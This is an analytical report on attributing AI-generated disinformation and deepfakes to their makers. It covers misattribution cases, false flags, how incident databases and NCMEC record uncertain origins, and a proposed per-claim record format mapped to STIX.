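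Platforms sometimes settle such questions themselves. In April 2026, TikTok reviewed 304 accounts in which AI-generated people praised Donald Trump, and concluded that their operators were spammers seeking engagement. TikTok found "zero indication" of covert influence, according to The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026). Its conclusion deserves weight because it can see registration data that outsiders cannot. But a platform may have no record of a payment made elsewhere, so finding no sign of a paying client does not rule one out.

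### Accounts wrongly tied to Russia

Twitter made the best-documented attribution mistake in this field, despite having all the data on its own platform. In January 2018, it announced that it had linked 3,841 accounts to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm (Twitter, 2018). In February 2019, it removed 228 of them from its public dataset because it now associated them with Venezuela.

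Twitter was reluctant to explain its methods, but Bloomberg News' *Twitter revises data on Russian trolls and 2017 activity* (2019) reports that, among other similarities, the operators of the 228 accounts and the Russian ones had used the same relatively obscure internet phone provider to create them. Few ordinary users would choose such a provider, so it would help to distinguish trolls from ordinary users. But people who create fake accounts in large numbers need many phone numbers and may well end up with the same few suppliers, in which case the provider would not help to distinguish one group of trolls from another. A list of rival explanations should make this limit clear.

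Others had relied on the mistaken attribution. The 228 accounts caused an apparent surge in Russian activity in 2017, which the Senate Intelligence Committee displayed at a hearing in August 2018. That month, Bloomberg News reported that stories copied from one partisan American website made up as much as 95% of the troll farm's English-language tweets in October 2017. The accounts that posted them in bulk turned out to be the Venezuelan ones. Researchers at Clemson University had studied the tweets for months and noticed the copying, but they had no way to check Twitter's list of accounts. Patrick Warren, one of the researchers, told Bloomberg News that spotting coordinated accounts is relatively easy, but identifying who runs them is hard even with Twitter's internal data.

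In June 2019, Twitter disclosed another 33 accounts from a Venezuelan network that had at first also seemed to belong to the Russian troll farm. Further analysis suggested that a commercial entity ran them. Twitter had been more cautious about 418 accounts it disclosed in January 2019. Most appeared to originate in Russia and much of their behaviour resembled the troll farm's, but Twitter declined to attribute them to it definitively. By then, anyone who wanted to imitate the troll farm could study its tweets in public datasets.

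### False flags

In a false flag, somebody plants misleading evidence on purpose, which nobody is known to have done in the Twitter case above. During Alabama's 2017 Senate election, thousands of Russian-looking Twitter accounts suddenly began following the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, and the national media reported it. Moore lost narrowly to the Democrat Doug Jones. A year later, The New York Times obtained an internal report in which a group working against Moore took credit for an "elaborate 'false flag' operation" that had planted the idea of Russian support. Jones (2019) attached the newspaper's articles to a complaint asking the Federal Election Commission to investigate.

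The followers were always poor evidence of Russian support. A candidate does not choose who follows the campaign's account, and anyone can buy followers. In the 2016 election, Russia's operators had made their accounts look American, so followers that looked openly Russian were at least as consistent with an imitator, or a cheap supplier of fake accounts, as with the Russian government.

This false flag has still not been fully attributed. In the internal report, the group claims credit for the scandal but does not say whether it bought the followers, and people who write such reports for their funders have a reason to exaggerate. Jonathon Morgan, a participant whose company had just written a report on Russian disinformation for the Senate, admitted creating a Facebook page under false pretences but said that the scheme with the Russian accounts "does not ring a bell".

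A second operation in the same election is better established. Democrats created a Facebook page called Dry Alabama to put off moderate Republicans. The page combined support for Moore with calls for a statewide ban on alcohol, and appeared to be the work of Baptist teetotallers. Matt Osborne, an activist who worked on the project, described it to the Times on the record. An attribution based on the page's content would have been wrong, and the Times noted that this kind of deception is hard to detect without help from an insider. Osborne's admission settled the project's purpose, but the names of the donors stayed secret.

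A false flag can also exploit what people believe about AI. On June 18, 2024, a post on X appeared to be an error message from a Russian propagandist whose ChatGPT credits had run out. It included an instruction in Russian to argue in support of Trump. The post seemed to reveal the origin, tool and prompt together, which almost never happens in a real investigation.

The message was a fake. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) explains that it contained invalid computer code and the wrong name for OpenAI's model, both of which outsiders could check. OpenAI also concluded from its own records that its models had not produced the message, although they had written some of the account's earlier posts, which argued with strangers about subjects ranging from motorcycles to whether the earth is flat. OpenAI judged that the activity likely came from the United States.

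The original post had only five reposts, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times as widely. According to Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024), the hoax spread further than any of the real attempts to misuse OpenAI's models described in the same company report. People who shared it had presumably asked whether a careless Russian troll could produce such a message. They should also have asked how easily somebody else could, since anyone could have typed it in a minute.

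Investigators can guard against being misled by giving less weight to evidence that a culprit can choose to display, such as language, profile pictures, follower lists and screenshots. Culprits can remove clues just as easily. The Russian operators whom OpenAI described in August 2026 disguised their language and used VPNs to get around the company's ban on users in Russia. Payment records and the accounts used to hire actors are harder for culprits to control, because other people hold copies of them.

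### Confessions and rulings

In a few cases, an admission or official ruling lets investigators check how reliable the earlier evidence was. For the Biden robocall, the regulator's penalty against Steve Kramer relied on evidence about people rather than the sound of the voice, including phone company records, emails, payments and an admission. In the Dutch case, the politics of the videos wrongly suggested a propagandist, but the trail from the hired actors led to someone who confessed. In the Dry Alabama case, the content also misleadingly suggested the opposite political camp.

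These examples suggest that transaction records identify people more reliably than content does, but there are too few examples to measure the difference. A confession may cover only the speaker's own part, as Morgan's did, and a denial is weak evidence because guilty and innocent people both have reason to make one. Courts and regulators normally decide only what they need to settle liability, so a judgement against a person who spread an image may not establish who generated it.

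### Why nobody knows the error rate

To calculate how often attributions are wrong, researchers would need to know the true answer for a large number of them, and they rarely do. Suppose investigators have published 100 attributions and later evidence has settled ten, nine of which proved correct. The other 90 are still unsettled, so the total number of correct attributions could be anywhere from 9 to 99. Researchers therefore can't conclude from the ten settled cases that 90% of all the attributions are right.

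The settled cases are probably not typical either. Culprits who leave payment records or talk to reporters are easier to identify, so investigators may be right more often in these cases than in the rest. But surprising mistakes attract more attention than routine confirmations, which could make attributions in the settled cases look less accurate than attributions usually are. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

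Twitter's correction affected 228 of 3,841 accounts, or about 6%, but this can't be used as a general error rate because it covers one company's dataset and includes only the mistakes that the company found and announced. Twitter also probably misjudged the 228 accounts as a group rather than one by one. The percentage also depends on what one counts, since most of the dataset's English-language tweets from October 2017 were misattributed.

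Tests with known answers would be more informative. Researchers could make harmless images with various tools, post them in test forums and private groups, and ask investigators to trace them without seeing the researchers' records. This would give an error rate for those conditions, but the rate in real cases would probably be higher because some people try to cover their tracks. Classifier tests already use known answers, but they measure the accuracy of one piece of evidence, not of the investigator's final verdict.

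Investigators could also give a probability with every claim, then later check whether the claims they called 80% likely proved true about 80% of the time. This check has the same selection problem, because it would count only settled cases, but it could still reveal that an investigator is regularly overconfident.

### A wrong name or silence

Without a known error rate, an investigator still has to decide what to publish. Let B be the benefit of naming the right culprit and H the harm of naming the wrong one, both compared with naming nobody. If p is the probability that the name is right, publishing it is worthwhile when

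p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (H + B)

If naming the wrong person or community would do nine times as much harm as naming the right one would do good, the investigator should be more than 90% sure before naming anyone. If the harm and benefit are equal, anything above 50% is enough. The 80% probability for Forum A would therefore justify naming it in the second case but not in the first. Nobody can measure the harm and benefit exactly, but the formula shows why accusing a private person takes more evidence than reporting that some accounts belong together.

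A wrong attribution can do serious harm. Lim warns of dire consequences if governments retaliate on the basis of one. Smith and colleagues expect organisations connected to Russia's influence operations to sue more often over regulators' decisions and account removals. Even a correct attribution can be expensive to defend, particularly for a small research group.

Viewers of AI-generated videos may also blame the person on screen. Cole Bennett, a Canadian political commentator, told Serapio that followers had sent in videos combining Bennett's face with an AI voice. In the Stolen Faces network, only 6.3% of comments called the video inauthentic or propaganda, and about one in ten addressed the narrator as a real person, according to CityNews. The actors in the Alberta videos did appear on camera, but they thought they were auditioning for other roles, according to DutchNews. Attributing the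 videos to the most visible person would have been wrong in all of these cases.

Waiting to publish can also do harm. The Stolen Faces network grew from two videos a day to 108 while the researchers were collecting data, and all its accounts were still active on November 11, after Quebec's election and Alberta's referendum. If the researchers had waited until they could name the operators, the network might have continued for months, and viewers would have had no warning.

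On November 12, the researchers published what they could establish, without naming who ran the accounts. The next day, CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026) reported that TikTok had removed accounts associated with the network. The timing suggests that the publication prompted the removal, although TikTok may already have been investigating. TikTok could act without knowing who ran the accounts because there was good evidence that they were deceptive.

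## Recording an uncertain origin in an incident report

As a full report, Stolen Faces had room to explain which of its claims were firm and which were only leads. An incident database has to fit such findings into a title, a short description and a few fields, which users then search and count. Most of the origins that editors record are inherited attributions, but editors decide whether to include the uncertainty expressed in the original.

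### The AI Incident Database's rules

The AI Incident Database issued new rules for its editors on October 1, 2026. Each record has fields for the alleged developer of the AI system, the alleged deployer, the alleged harmed parties and the implicated systems. The word "alleged" is part of the field name, so it applies regardless of the evidence, and a company that has admitted building a tool gets the same label as one accused in a single anonymous post.

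Editors can show the difference in the title and description. Atherton and McGregor tell them to match the wording to the evidence:

- "Reportedly" or "allegedly" for an accusation in a news report or a pending lawsuit
- A direct statement of anything a company has admitted, with caution about what it still contests
- A direct statement of what a court or regulator has found
- "Allegedly" even after a settlement, if nobody admitted wrongdoing

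If people disagree about whether AI made a video, the report's title should attribute the finding, as in "Video Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated". According to the guide, a detection tool's result may not be enough to state as fact that AI made the video.

The guide does not allow editors to infer a developer from a system's visual style or from how common a tool is. This rule is sensible because even trained classifiers often attribute an image to the wrong generator when it comes from a model absent from their training data. Also, if editors assigned unidentified images to the most popular tool, its count would rise, and later editors would have more reason to guess it again. Similarly, under the guide, an account's location, language or choice of themes does not by itself establish state control.

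When the name is unknown, editors should enter a role, such as "scammers" or "generative AI developers", instead of creating an "Unknown" tag. If the role is also uncertain, they leave out the entry. They can explain the gap in an optional note, using the template in the guide: "the specific model or developer has not been publicly identified." Editors should use these notes sparingly. If later reporting undermines an important claim, they should revise the record, and they may have to remove it from the incident collection if the evidence no longer supports AI involvement.

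The record has no field for the origin community. A platform that carried the content can go under implicated systems, and the members of a group can go under deployers. A Telegram group that made an image may therefore look the same in the record as one that only passed it on.

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, the database's editors acknowledged that its core method did not explicitly address uncertainty and left this to additional classification schemes (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). In one scheme, annotators label each judgement about an incident as "known" or "potential" and record the supporting passage and their reasoning. This would suit uncertain origins well, but the scheme covers technical failures, and the tool behind a deepfake often works as intended. By 2024, annotators had applied the scheme to 188 of more than 750 incidents.

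### The dispute over "Unknown" tags

The AI Incident Database's tag *Unknown generative AI tools* illustrates the case against "Unknown" tags. Every tag in the database is an entity with its own page, list of incidents and list of related entities. This tag's page lists Russia's military intelligence service, an Iranian hacking group and scammers who impersonated the YouTuber MrBeast as related entities. Their incidents may have nothing in common except that nobody had identified all the tools.

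Such tags also distort counts. If editors applied "Unknown generative AI tools" to enough incidents, it could rank as the most frequently misused product in the database. One scam network has three tags for unknown deployers, covering cryptocurrency scammers, AI-themed investment scammers and the operators of some malicious infrastructure, plus a general "Scammers" tag. Anyone counting entities would find four groups where there may be only one.

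The tag's meaning varies between records. The record on the Iranian hackers names several products, including the voice programs Voicemod and Murf AI, so the tag there means that other tools remain unidentified. In other records, it means that nobody has identified any tool.

The tags are useful because they let users count the incidents with missing information. Suppose investigators trace 40 out of 100 incidents to tool A and 10 to tool B, but can't identify the tool in the other 50. Tool A's true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. A user who sees only the 50 incidents with an identified tool would conclude that tool A was responsible for 80% of all incidents.

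Role classes don't solve this problem. The guide recommends using them alongside names, so "generative AI developers" can appear both on records that name a developer and on records that don't. A user could search for records with a class and no name, but an empty field can mean several things. Editors who revise an old incident for another reason don't have to research its implicated systems, so a blank in that field may only mean that nobody has filled it in.

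The guide is right to stop editors from entering "unknown" as if it were the name of a product or person, but it should give them another place to record that the origin is unknown. A separate status field with "unknown" as an option would let users count these incidents without creating a fictitious entity.

### How databases recorded the Swift images

An incident record can omit uncertainty about where material came from. The New York Times wrote that the sexual images of Taylor Swift "probably originated" in a 4chan challenge, but the title of one entry in the OECD's automated monitor says that they "Originate from" it.

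The monitor has at least three more entries on the same case. The explanation in the OECD's *Microsoft CEO demands AI guardrails after viral Taylor Swift deepfakes* (2024) names Microsoft Designer as the tool, without qualification. *AI-Generated Taylor Swift Deepfake Porn Sparks Social Media Outcry* (2024) names no tool in its summary, but some of its automatic notes on individual articles name Designer, and another gives Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples. *AI-generated Taylor Swift deepfake porn prompts platform bans and US legislation* (2024) names neither a tool nor an origin. Someone counting entries would therefore find four incidents, one attributed to 4chan and one to Designer.

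The AI Incident Database has a single record of the Taylor Swift deepfakes, with 31 news reports attached. Its title mentions only an increase in deepfake nudes of Swift on social media, so it can't mislead readers about the origin. The description, shown on the database's *Microsoft Designer* page, states the origin as fact in a sentence that begins "Originating from a Telegram group", but one of the attached news reports says only that the images "may have originated" there.

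| Record | Origin | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | "Probably" a 4chan challenge | Names tools that the challenge targeted, but not the source of the images |
| OECD, 4chan entry | 4chan challenge, as fact | No product |
| OECD, Microsoft entry | None | Designer, as fact |
| OECD, outcry entry | None | None in the summary, several in the notes |
| OECD, platform bans entry | None | None |
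| AI Incident Database | None in the title, a Telegram group in the description | Designer, as an alleged developer |

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 632* lists the Times article among its 31 reports, but its description and fields do not mention 4chan. The listed deployers are "Users in a Telegram group" and "Users on X", although the users on X may only have reposted the images. Designer is in the developer field, but the current rules would put a product under implicated systems. An automatic classification also gives "AI" as the main cause of the harm, although people deliberately tried to get around safeguards.

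An editor could fix the description in one sentence: "The images reportedly circulated in a Telegram group before spreading on X, and researchers said they probably came from a 4chan community." This is barely longer than the current wording and follows the database's existing rules.

### NCMEC's "Generative AI" checkbox

A badly designed field can mislead far more people than a badly worded title. US companies report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC on a standard form with a checkbox labelled "Generative AI". According to the form's documentation, ticking it means the file is believed to contain AI-generated content. But Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies also ticked it when they found known abuse images in AI training data, received a text prompt asking for such material, or caught a user uploading a known image as part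 of a prompt.

In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the generative AI box ticked, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The New York Times presented the figure as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and a US Senate press release cited the article. About 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, which had scanned training data for known images. Amazon later said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, which means at least 78% of the total did not.

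The 1.5 million AI-related reports in NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* include 1,098,047 from Amazon. Human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376 of Amazon's reports as abuse material, and the company retracted the other 1,093,671. Without the retracted reports, about 400,000 remain, so the increase over 2024 was roughly sixfold, not 22-fold.

Even the corrected total combines very different events. NCMEC's *The work never stops* explains that the total covers files, chats and other activity in which generative AI was connected to the exploitation "in some way". NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made abuse material. Its separate figure for users who generated or possessed such material is just over 7,000. Attempts presumably make up most of the difference.

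Amazon's reports also show why a record should distinguish information that nobody has from information that somebody has not provided. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Amazon said it lacked the data needed for an actionable report but did not explain why. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the company chose not to give details. Amazon later supplied the web addresses of the confirmed material, so it could evidently get at least some of the missing information.

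NCMEC's statistics use "origin" in yet another sense, for where the upload took place rather than the forum or tool an image came from. In 2025, 77% of reports involved uploads by users outside the United States, 9% were US-based and 14% had an "unknown origin". If all of Amazon's training-data reports fell into the unknown group, they would make up more than a third of it. A form that asks for origin should therefore specify which kind.

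### What AI incident laws ask for

Laws on AI incidents require even less detail. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers don't have to identify the community, prompt or user involved. The definition also excludes nearly all image abuse, because it covers catastrophic harm and events such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline but requires much the same information.

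Paeth and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious" incidents to the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a sexual deepfake could qualify. But the main reporting duty applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and most image generators aren't classed as high-risk.

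The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is more useful for attribution. A company that has signed its safety chapter should report which model was involved, the chain of events, the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed. These details cover the tool and the prompting technique but not specifically the community, which the company may not know anyway. The reports go to the European Commission rather than to the public.

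Incident databases will therefore continue to depend mainly on news reports and on what companies choose to publish.

### The study of 821 deepfake attacks

A widely quoted count by tool also came from news reports. Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, examined 1,760 reports and identified 821 separate attacks in the first half of 2026. The headline of Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* says that Grok "was linked to most of them", but the article's first sentence says that Grok accounted for 87% of the AI-generated *files* connected to the attacks.

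One attack can involve a single cloned phone call or a million pictures. According to Begeek's *Grok* (2026), the study counted about 3.46 million files. If the 87% refers to this total, Grok made about 3 million of them. Begeek had reported earlier in the year that Grok was posting millions of sexualised images on X, so that one episode could account for nearly the whole figure. The 87% could therefore hold even if Grok was involved in only a handful of the 821 attacks. Only 137 of the attacks, about one in six, involved sexual images, which fits poorly with the impression that such images dominated the list.

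The percentage covers only files that the researchers could count and link to a particular tool. Begeek mentions this limit but does not say how many of the 821 attacks had an identified tool, so readers can't calculate Grok's share of the attacks. If the researchers had identified the tool in 200 attacks, and it was Grok in 50 of them, Grok would account for 25% of the attacks with a known tool but between 6% and 82% of all 821.

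The true range might be narrower. Many people made images with Grok by publicly replying to posts on X, so unidentified attacks are probably less likely to involve Grok than identified ones, though the study's headline figure can't show by how much.

### A record with one entry per claim

A database could avoid most of these problems by giving each claim its own entry, so that good evidence about the tool doesn't make a guess about the forum look more certain. An entry would contain the following fields:

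- **Claim and value:** a sentence that can be true or false, such as "members of this forum made the image", and the name or date it gives.
- **Status:** assessed, unknown, not investigated, disputed or withheld.
- **Likelihood:** a range of probabilities.
- **Confidence:** low, moderate or high.
- **Evidence type:** the matching cell of Pamment and Smith's evidence matrix, such as open and behavioural.
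- **Source:** who made the judgement, and where they published it.
- **Inherited:** yes or no, and if yes, whose conclusion the source repeated.
- **Rival explanations:** what else could account for the evidence.
- **Date and revision history:** when an editor last assessed the claim, what changed and why.

"Assessed" means that there is enough evidence for a judgement, even an uncertain one. The other statuses separate situations that an empty field would confuse:

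- **Unknown:** somebody looked for the answer, but the evidence did not settle it.
- **Not investigated:** the sources describe no attempt to find out.
- **Disputed:** people with relevant evidence contradict each other.
- **Withheld:** somebody has the answer and has not published it.

Each status calls for a different next step. A journalist might take up a question that nobody has investigated, while a court order may be the only way to get information that a company is withholding. Editors should use "withheld" only if they have evidence that the information exists, because the word implies that someone chose not to release it. The status can also change without any new publication. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, the information it was withholding may no longer exist.

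The "inherited" field would be particularly useful after a correction. When Twitter changed its attribution of 228 accounts from Russia to Venezuela, nobody had a list of the studies that relied on the original attribution. If each entry identified the attribution it repeated, software could find all the entries that needed review.

Recording six claims for each incident would add work for editors. The AI Incident Database added 148 records in three months, which would have required nearly 900 entries. Editors might also invent percentages to fill the fields. A reasonable minimum would be a status and a source for every claim, with a likelihood only where the evidence supports one. Ranges would reduce false precision. On the British government's probability yardstick, for example, "probably" means 55–75%, so an editor can record the Times' wording as that range instead of guessing a single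 figure.

### The Swift case, filled in

A full entry for the origin of the Swift images might look like this:

- **Claim and value:** Members of a 4chan community made the images that went viral on X on January 24, 2024.
- **Status:** Assessed.
- **Likelihood:** 55–75%.
- **Confidence:** Moderate. The thread shows that its users made such images, but nobody has published a match between a picture in it and a viral one.
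- **Evidence type:** Behavioural, from open sources.
- **Source:** Graphika, as reported by The New York Times in February 2024.
- **Inherited:** Yes. The Times reported Graphika's conclusion, and the database would repeat it.
- **Rival explanations:** Members of the Telegram group made the images, a celebrity-image website made them, or the 4chan users made only similar ones.
- **Date:** December 5, 2026.
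- **Revision history:** In January 2024, the value would have been a Telegram group, following early news reports. Graphika's finding would have changed it to 4chan in February.

The history matters here because the earlier reports were not simply wrong. The images probably did pass through the Telegram group, which now belongs in a separate entry about their route. The other claims, in shortened form, are:

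| Claim | Status | Likelihood | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI generated the images | Assessed | 95–100% | High | Reporters and researchers agree, and the companies did not dispute it |
| They were on Telegram before they flooded X | Assessed | 80–90% | Moderate | 404 Media saw the same images in both places |
| They were online by January 15 | Assessed | 55–75% | Low | One newspaper's report about a website, which may have posted other images |
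| A Microsoft image generator made them | Disputed | 55–75% | Low | The Telegram group used one, but OpenAI denied that its tools made the images |
| The makers used wording that got past a filter | Assessed | 55–75% | Low | Users in the thread shared such methods, but nobody has tied one to these images |
| A particular person made them | Not investigated | None | None | The sources describe no search for individuals |

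These ranges are judgements, and another editor could reasonably choose different ones. The last column gives the reasons, so readers can see where they disagree. Four of the claims have the same likelihood, but the evidence for the 4chan claim is stronger than for the other three. A single field could not show that difference.

In February 2024, Microsoft said only that it was still investigating, which does not show that it is withholding a result. Its logs may have contained the answer or nothing useful. Until there is evidence either way, the result of that search is unknown.

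### Carrying the record in STIX

Databases could exchange such entries in STIX, the threat-data format whose confidence scale has the problems described earlier. STIX describes people, tools and events as separate objects and connects them with relationship objects. In the Swift case, one relationship would connect the incident to the 4chan community and another to a Microsoft image generator. This structure suits a record with one entry per claim, because each relationship has its own identifier, dates and sources.

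| Field in the record | Place in STIX 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Claim and value | A relationship between two objects |
| Source | External references attached to the relationship |
| Date and revisions | Creation and modification times, with the same identifier for every version |
| Dispute | An opinion object, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" |
| Rival explanations | A note, or a separate relationship for each explanation |
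| Limits on sharing | Data markings, on the whole object or on a single field |
| Status, likelihood, confidence, evidence type, inherited | An extension |

The standard STIX relationship "originates-from" points to a geographical location, so it doesn't fit a forum, but users can define their own relationship, such as "first-shared-in". An editor should also record the community as an "identity" rather than a "threat actor", the object usually used for hackers. Otherwise, every program that imported the record would list all the users of a 4chan board as attackers.

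The standard confidence field is best left empty, because values of 70 or more count as "high" in STIX's conversion table. If an editor entered a 75% likelihood for the 4chan claim, another program would show it as high confidence, although the evidence is only moderate. An extension can store likelihood and confidence separately. A program that doesn't support the extension will show neither, which is better than showing the wrong value.

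Only the organisation that created a STIX object may issue a new version of it. OpenAI could contest the claim about the tool by publishing an opinion that refers to the relationship, and readers would see both. Many programs keep only the latest version of an object, so the extension should also contain a short revision history.

### What to leave out of a public record

Describing an origin more precisely can do more harm to the people in the record. The name of a famous victim like Swift is already public, but Atherton and McGregor advise editors to record most victims as a class, such as "elderly scam victims", and to add a name only if it matters to the incident. With intimate images, leaving out the name may not protect the victim. "A student at a certain school, in a group chat of her classmates" could identify a girl to everyone who knows her, so the public entry might name only the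 type of service and the country.

The exact address of the origin thread belongs in a restricted version of the record for police and researchers. STIX markings can label the field as restricted, but they don't encrypt or remove it, so someone has to delete it before publication.

The public record can state that users got past a filter with indirect wording, while the company that runs the tool receives the exact prompts. Editors have to check for working prompts in the attached sources as well as in their own summary. Editors following the AI Incident Database's guide must preserve the complete substantive text of each news report, so a working prompt quoted in an article would end up in the public archive even if the description left it out.

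Defamation law is a further reason to keep claims separate. In England and the United States, a person who repeats a defamatory accusation can generally be liable for it, and adding "allegedly" gives limited protection. An accurate report of a court case is usually safer. Before naming a private person or company, an editor should check that the evidence supports the specific claim made about them, not just a related one, and ask them for a response. The entry can then include any denial alongside the accusation.

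If a database wrongly names someone as the maker of an abusive image and later corrects the entry, a complete revision history would preserve the accusation for anyone who searches for the name. European data protection law gives people the right to have inaccurate information about them corrected, and in some cases erased. Editors can instead note in the history that they withdrew an identification on a certain date because the evidence did not support it, without repeating the name.
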